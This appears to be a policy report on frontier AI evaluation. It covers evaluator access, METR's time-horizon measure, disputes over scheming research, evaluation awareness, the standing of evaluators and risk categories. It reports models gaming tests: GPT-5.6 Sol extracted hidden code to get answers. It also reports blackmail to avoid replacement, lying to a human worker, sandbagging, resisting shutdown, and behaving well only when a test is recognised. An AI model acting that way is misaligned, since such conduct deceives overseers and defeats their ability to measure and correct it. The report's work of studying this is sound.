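Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with a large jump in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a large jump where the decision to deploy depends on the results. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Many outside tests fall short even of AL1. SecureBio's access to a helpful-only version of Astra fits that level, but METR's three weeks with GPT-5 fell short of the 20 business days it requires, and Apollo had Astra for only three days. On this scale, no outside evaluator has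 yet had enough access for a release to depend on its results.

Developers have reason to be cautious about access, because the word probabilities that improve a test can also help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a helpful-only version holds a dangerous tool. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support, reports that developers restrict access for fear of leaks, leaving evaluators without information they need. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. Testers could, for example, work through a controlled connection that keeps the weights on the developer's own computers. This seems plausible for grey-box tests, but few developers have offered enough of that access to show how well the protections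 would work.

### The rise of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. It became widely trusted in 2025, but by mid-2026 the strongest models were too capable for it to measure reliably.

The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for four hours. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

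To calculate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable times. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and checks the successes for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which has this form:

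P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If a model had a horizon of four hours and b were 1, it would succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hours of human work are easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam, and METR could compare models from several years on one scale. The trend was also more reliable than any single figure, because the tasks varied so much in length, by a factor of roughly 10,000, that moderate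 errors in timing them had little effect on the growth rate.

METR also used time horizons to judge risk. It cited an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max when it judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. The estimate ranged widely, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but even the upper end was low enough that the judgment probably did not depend on the exact figure.

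### Where the measure reached its limit

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR had few that were long enough. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of the measure's main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 (METR, 2026). For most of the longer tasks, METR had also only estimated how long humans would take. Another METR analysis (2026) found that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

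In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. There were hardly any tasks beyond that point, so the curve's position there depended on a handful of results and on its assumed shape.

Cheating made matters worse. GPT-5.4's raw results came out at about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers disqualified some of the successes and the estimate fell to about 6. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

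| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks METR most needed.

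METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader who accepts it relies less on METR's own test than on METR's judgment and OpenAI's scores.

METR responded by building harder tests. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

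Most tasks in METR's original time-horizon set were self-contained and had answers that a program could check, but much real work is neither self-contained nor checkable in this way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can handle in practice are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. METR has long warned against reading the measure as a forecast of automated jobs, and it found that models do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole. A time horizon can therefore overstate how useful a model is in an office, but it may not overstate danger to the same degree, because computer break-ins often have a clear measure of success, which office work lacks.

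### The dispute over scheming evaluations

Tests for scheming cover a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when nobody has told it to, as well as its capabilities.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI criticised the quality of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took it as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it.

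The team criticized research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past an anti-robot check and falsely told him it was blind. Accounts seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

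The point about controls is the most damaging. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects, and the models did so. An obedient model would do the same, but the researchers presented the result as a warning that models could hide their abilities from evaluators. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar point about models that resist being shut down after receiving conflicting instructions. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and that would not be evidence of a threat to humanity.

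Several researchers defended their work in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Aengus Lynch had led an Anthropic study in which models threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from replacing them. In June 2025, before the UK AISI paper appeared, he said that his team had closed off the harmless options one by one, but that the models could always have accepted being replaced. After the paper came out, his colleague Evan Hubinger said Anthropic had been open about the study being a stress test and not a picture of normal use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected to having his work grouped with the rest. His study had compared models told that refusals would lead to retraining with models not told this, and UK AISI itself had praised its controls. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, said the criticisms did not apply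 to every study, a point the UK AISI paper also makes.

The two sides are partly defending different claims. If a developer says that its model never blackmails anyone, one contrived case refutes the claim, even without a control group. But that case is almost worthless for estimating how often the model would blackmail people in ordinary use. Evaluators need counts and comparisons for that, and UK AISI's criticism seems right on this point. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question for safety is how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

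UK AISI's later test of Astra came closer to this standard because it compared two sets of instructions over many runs. Attacks fell sharply under the stricter instructions, which showed that the wording made a great difference. A single alarming transcript could not have shown this.

### When a model recognises the test

Developers test a model's behaviour to predict how it will behave in use. The prediction is sound only if the model acts in much the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this less certain.

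Suppose the test in the earlier example looks for a tendency to sabotage users' work instead of the dangerous capability, and would catch 70 per cent of the models with this tendency if none of them recognised that they were being tested. If half of them recognise the test and behave well for that reason, it catches only 35 per cent. The probability that a model has the tendency after a good result is then 0.13 ÷ 0.89, or about 15 per cent instead of 7. If all of them recognised the test and behaved well, a good result would give no reassurance.

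Recognizing a test can distort bad results too. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation during UK AISI's exercise, and a model may be more willing to attack when it expects no real harm. The test would then exaggerate the danger, though perhaps not by much, since the same model could also mistake a real network for a simulation.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, shows how hard such results are to interpret. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of sandbagging. But according to OpenAI, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The model may have no inclination to sandbag, or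 it may have answered honestly because it recognised the test's purpose.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AISI doubt some of the evidence for evaluation awareness. In one well-known study, models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. The team objected that sorting other people's transcripts is different from knowing one's own situation, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing where its own computer is. This is a fair objection to the word "awareness". But if anything about a test changes the model's behaviour, the result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use, whether or not the model knows it is being tested.

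Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, and they can make tests more realistic. But the written reasoning may omit what influenced the answer, and neither method would reliably expose a model that had learned to hide its behaviour well. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to evade detection. It thinks a traditional test before release cannot rule out such evasion, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

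## How evaluators gain recognition

An evaluator with excellent tests can still lack standing, because developers control access to unreleased models and nobody has to act on the results. Evaluators gain standing mainly in four ways. A developer can invite an evaluator to test its models. A government can create or endorse an evaluator. A law can require developers to use outside evaluators and define who qualifies. An evaluator can also earn a reputation with people other than the developer, such as ministers, journalists, customers and fellow researchers. Most evaluators rely on more than one of these.

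### What an invitation gives

The team that became METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, when it tested GPT-4 before the model's launch. Many people took this for an audit. METR later said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and had never meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as research collaboration, or as informal pilots of what an audit might involve.

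One reason METR gave was that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Another was that the companies did not formally expect its findings to inform their deployment decisions. A third was that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI did not let METR train GPT-4 further or test the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that METR would need both to judge the launched model's riskier abilities reliably.

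METR still benefited from the invitation, gaining experience that few outsiders had and having its work appear in the system card of the world's most famous AI model. But the public credited METR with a role that neither it nor OpenAI had agreed to. A developer can benefit from such confusion without saying anything false, because readers who see an outside tester's name may assume that the tester approved the release.

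An evaluator that is invited once also has no guarantee of being invited again. When it made its statement, METR wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but had none. Access has improved since then, as its three weeks with GPT-5 show, but the basic position is similar. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly promoted independent evaluators, yet their companies can limit those evaluators' access and do without their work.

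### CAISI's standing inside the US government

The American government gave CAISI its standing, then withdrew much of it during 2026. The Biden administration set up the centre within the Commerce Department, but no statute established it, so the Trump administration has been able to rename it, replace its head and restrict its work without asking Congress.

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* says the Washington Post attributed his removal to his past at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had always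 been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, then became acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent leader.

The government also made CAISI less visible. In May the Commerce Department removed the announcement of CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported who gave the instruction, citing unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and Hindustan Times carried the account in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt itself is better established, because the reports stopped appearing and in August members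 of Congress began asking why.

The order asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The framework for this testing was complete by August, but CAISI had not resumed its public assessments by November. The administration declined to release key documents about the framework, even though it had reached an agreement with a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

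CAISI continued to test models in private, and its technical staff are among the most respected in Washington. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to them. When the government restricted two Anthropic models in the summer, CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. CAISI kept its expertise but lost much of its epistemic authority with the public, because people cannot defer to findings they never see.

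The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still publishes some guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it worked with two security agencies on ten voluntary practices, published in October, for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits. Such general guidance is useful to developers, but the public cannot use it to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

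In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but attention would do little for the centre's credibility if readers could no longer tell whether a finding came from its scientists or from the White House.

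A statute would make CAISI harder to sideline. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill, co-written by Obernolte, before Democrats took control of the House in January. That bill would establish CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). CAISI's current allocation is $10 million. Legal status and a secure budget would protect CAISI from some political pressure, but a president could still choose a weak director, and a statute alone would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's results.

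### UK AISI and the American request

UK AISI also has no regulatory powers and depends on developers' consent, but it has been more influential than CAISI. Its budget is almost six times CAISI's according to Transformer, or about eight times according to Associated Press, and it has more than three times the staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

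Developers also have a practical reason to invite UK AISI to test their models, since it may find flaws before criminals do. It has a public record of such discoveries. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. This doesn't prove that CAISI's testing was worse, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies could not publish.

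The British institute's record did not protect it from American politics. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Sources in both governments described the request, so it is fairly well supported, but no one had confirmed it on the record.

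Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the American official's explanation that the developers are American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not always exclude the British. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. The policy and the Astra test are compatible if American agencies examined Astra first.

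Two days before Politico's report, OpenAI and Anthropic had released three more models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) summarised reports that the institute would not get access to the new models, but neither company confirmed this to him.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters repeated the report without confirming it, and representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to its questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the request.

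De Zoete has attributed the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers. The episode suggests that such trust may not be enough if the developer's own government objects. The request came the same week that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety and regulation. Britain can fund the institute generously and give its advice weight in London, but it has no direct way to make an American company hand over an unreleased model.

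### What the law requires of outside evaluators

A law that requires developers to get an outside assessment can give evaluators a more secure role, because developers cannot simply stop inviting them. Such a law must also define who qualifies as an evaluator, and Illinois, California and the European Union have approached this differently.

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), several American states now require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. The audit requirement creates demand for evaluators and puts them in a firmer position than METR had with GPT-4, when evaluation was voluntary. But its value depends on who may perform the audit and what they are allowed to see. A developer free to choose its auditor could pick the least demanding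 firm that the law allows.

California has concentrated on the auditors. By October 2026 it had enacted laws that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring. The two bills behind this effort, AB 1405 and SB 813, initially proposed different roles for the state. As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would have published information about them and let people report misconduct. Such a register helps the public trace a bad auditor, but the state may list an auditor without examining its competence.

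The first version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against certain lawsuits if its model injured someone or damaged property. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, and this version went much further than the final terms. It remains the clearest example of how a state could make an evaluator's opinion valuable to a developer, whether or not the developer agreed with it.

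The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the most detailed conditions. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test a model for the serious risks the code covers, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

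To qualify under the code, evaluators need substantial expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in testing models, and good information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets. No public body certifies that evaluators meet these requirements. The developer judges whether a candidate qualifies, though the European Commission's AI Office can question its choice. The Act separately allows the Commission to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts would have a stronger position than evaluators chosen by a developer, because a public authority would give them both their appointment and their access.

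The code's exemption for failed searches is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, since a developer could otherwise be blocked from proceeding through no fault of its own. But it also weakens the evaluators' position, because a shortage of qualified evaluators makes it easier for developers to proceed without one.

Congress might change the American arrangements again. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would include independent third-party evaluation. In November, Democrat Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, was reworking it to require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her version would override only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

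### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page agreement, each company promises internal controls over its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

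The Accord is voluntary and leaves any legislation for later. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories plan to meet regularly to establish standards, so the companies under audit will have a large part in deciding what the auditors look for. Other federal guidance also favours outside audits without requiring them. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices CAISI helped to write for handling AI incidents include using independent external auditors.

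On 3 December the White House announced dates for the Accord's main steps, which CNA (2026) listed:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

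The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Hiring auditors early could help if they get a say in the standards, but it could also leave them checking controls against rules that their clients wrote after hiring them. The Accord guarantees auditors work while the companies keep their promise, but the client still chooses the auditor. An auditor under the Accord may also do a quite different job from METR or UK AISI, because it can confirm that a monitoring system runs as intended without finding out what the model can do.

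### Reputation and the example of credit rating agencies

Reputation is the only one of the four sources that doesn't depend directly on a company or a state. METR became widely known for its time-horizon measurements, which it can make on publicly available models. If every developer stopped inviting METR to test unreleased models, journalists and officials would probably still cite its work for some time. But its reputation would give it less influence over a release, because it could no longer test the model beforehand.

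Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay bonds, have a similar but longer history. John Moody began publishing ratings of American railway bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors, who had no obligation to buy them. On the traditional view, investors use ratings because they have proved accurate, and an agency has a strong reason to be careful because it would lose its reputation and its business if it misled them.

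The American legal scholar Frank Partnoy challenged this view in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). In the 1930s, regulators began using credit ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, tied brokers' capital requirements to the ratings of a few approved agencies. A good rating from one of these agencies then gave bondholders legal advantages. Partnoy called this a "regulatory licence" and argued that borrowers would pay for a rating to get those advantages, even if investors learned nothing new from it.

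The SEC's approval of a fourth agency in 2003, the Canadian firm DBRS, helps to separate the two explanations. DBRS had already been publishing ratings, so the approval changed their legal status but gave investors no new information about the borrowers. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010) found that borrowers' interest rates then moved in the direction of their DBRS ratings. A rating one notch better was associated with borrowing costs 0.39 percentage points lower, and the effect was larger near the line that separated bonds regulators favoured from the rest. The larger effect near that line suggests that the rules themselves mattered, though investors may also have read the approval as a sign of quality.

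The financial crisis also tested the idea that mistakes destroy a rating agency. The official American inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded, yet the big agencies survived and still dominate the market. This fits Partnoy's account better than the traditional one, but his account does not fully explain why the agencies kept their position after Congress told regulators in 2010 to remove ratings from their rules. Habit, private contracts that refer to ratings, and the lack of an obvious replacement probably all helped.

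For an AI evaluator, the corresponding test is whether a developer would still want its opinion if no rule or promise called for one.

| Evaluator | Account that fits better | Who could remove its standing |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Reputation | Developers, by refusing access; readers, by losing confidence in its work |
| SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular | Reputation, mostly among developers and specialists | Developers |
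| UK AISI | Reputation, backed by public money | Developers and the British government; the US government could also limit its access |
| CAISI | Neither: it depends on political support | The White House and the Commerce Department |
| Auditors under state laws | Regulation, in part | The state, and the developers that hire them |
| Auditors under the Accord | Closer to regulation, though only a promise creates the demand | The developers that hire them |

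None of these bodies yet has a regulatory licence as strong as the one Partnoy described. Bank regulators treated a bond differently depending on its rating, but a developer required to commission an audit can comply even if the results are bad, unless the law attaches consequences to them. The first version of SB 813 would have come closest, because a favourable certificate would have protected the developer in court.

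Partnoy's criticism is therefore more a warning about where the new laws could lead than a description of METR or UK AISI today. But reputation gives AI evaluators less incentive to be accurate than it gives rating agencies. Investors eventually learn whether a rating was any good because they see whether the bond defaults, while a mistaken finding that a model is safe may never come to light. Some legal recognition seems necessary, since reputation alone cannot secure access. Recognition would harm quality less if the public body that granted it also checked samples of the evaluators' work and could withdraw the recognition.

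Recognition can also keep newcomers out. For decades, the SEC published no clear criteria for approving rating agencies, and an agency had to be widely used already to count as "nationally recognized". The EU code's requirement that evaluators have experience testing models could have a similar effect, since they gain much of that experience when developers invite them to test.

### Who is left out

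Most of the evaluators that developers and governments consult are American or British. Researchers elsewhere take part in international tests but often do not control them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, money and model access it needs).

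Kenya's AI Safety Institute, the network's only African member, took part in a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. In an earlier exercise they had only done annotation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the 2025 exercise, and the published documents do not show Kenya running any models. The Kenyan researchers are co-authors of the report, but co-authorship doesn't mean they could repeat the test themselves or choose the next one.

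Adan and colleagues found similar arrangements in the African projects. Some teams supplied data or labour for tests that others had designed. A second group designed its own tests but needed outsiders' computing power or access to run them, and was at most partly independent. A third group had more control over its resources but too few of them to work at a larger scale.

The study relies on published documents, so it may miss work that teams never recorded, and its twelve projects are too few for precise estimates. Still, it shows that more participation doesn't necessarily give evaluators more authority. For example, a company can give a team free credits to test its model this year, then end the offer before the next model comes out.

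The absence of such teams also affects what the tests cover. A model that refuses to help with a scam in English may still write a convincing one in Kiswahili, and an evaluator in London or San Francisco may not think to check. That gap would harm people in Kenya, yet their institute has no recognised way to get an unreleased American model to test itself.

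## How risk categories turn test results into release decisions

A developer's safety framework sets out how test scores inform the decision to release a model. Staff compare the scores with levels they set beforehand, weigh them against other evidence, and place the model in a risk category, which determines the safeguards it needs. Executives then decide whether those safeguards are good enough and who may use which parts of the model. Outside evaluators can contribute evidence at each step, but the developer wrote the categories, which limits the effect evaluators' findings can have.

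### High, Critical and Anthropic's equivalents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

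| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
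| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that a person could not have got otherwise. For biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the AI tools already on the market, small improvements could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the risk threshold.

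A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divides chemical and biological risk in a similar place. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic has a separate threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research.

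These definitions leave a lot to judgment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a well-funded group might get a lot of help from a model and still be unable to make a new weapon. Another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same results.

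### From scores to a category

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the High or Critical category. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has reached that category or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outsiders. It considers all the available evidence, so a high score does not automatically put a model in a category.

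OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached High in biology. The last column applies the adjustment for refusals explained earlier.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
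| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its raw scores and three with the adjustment. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. It also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and said laboratory studies might eventually change the rating.

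OpenAI ran four harder tests for Critical, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting which altered virus shells would package properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI chose these tasks as stand-ins for skills a weapon-maker would need, though none of them involves making a weapon. It consulted 14 outside experts on where to set three of the thresholds and admitted that setting them was difficult.

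A result just below a threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the score is uncertain and the threshold may be in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum thinks it is especially useful for outsiders to repeat tests whose results fall close to a threshold. Repeating a test would catch a mistake in the score, but someone would also have to review the threshold.

### How Astra became Critical

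The cybersecurity rating depended less on fixed scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on its own tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, which suggests that they had little part in this first conclusion.

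"Cannot rule out" is a much lower standard of proof than finding that the model has the capability, but OpenAI still tightened its security immediately. If it had waited until it was sure, it might have spent weeks running a Critical model under precautions meant for a High one.

Over the next three weeks OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks. OpenAI doubted this score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

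OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack real products without suggesting any ideas. Astra carried out the browser attack described earlier. In less than 12 hours, it also found a flaw in a hardened operating system and used it to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

That conclusion still took some judgment, because the definition refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI had described successful attacks on two. Irregular, the outside security firm, reported that Astra had found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but reported no success against a fully hardened target. On Irregular's evidence alone, OpenAI could have defended a rating of High. Outside testing supported the view that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor, but OpenAI's own experiments determined which of the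 two categories applied.

### What the rating led to

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not contain that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

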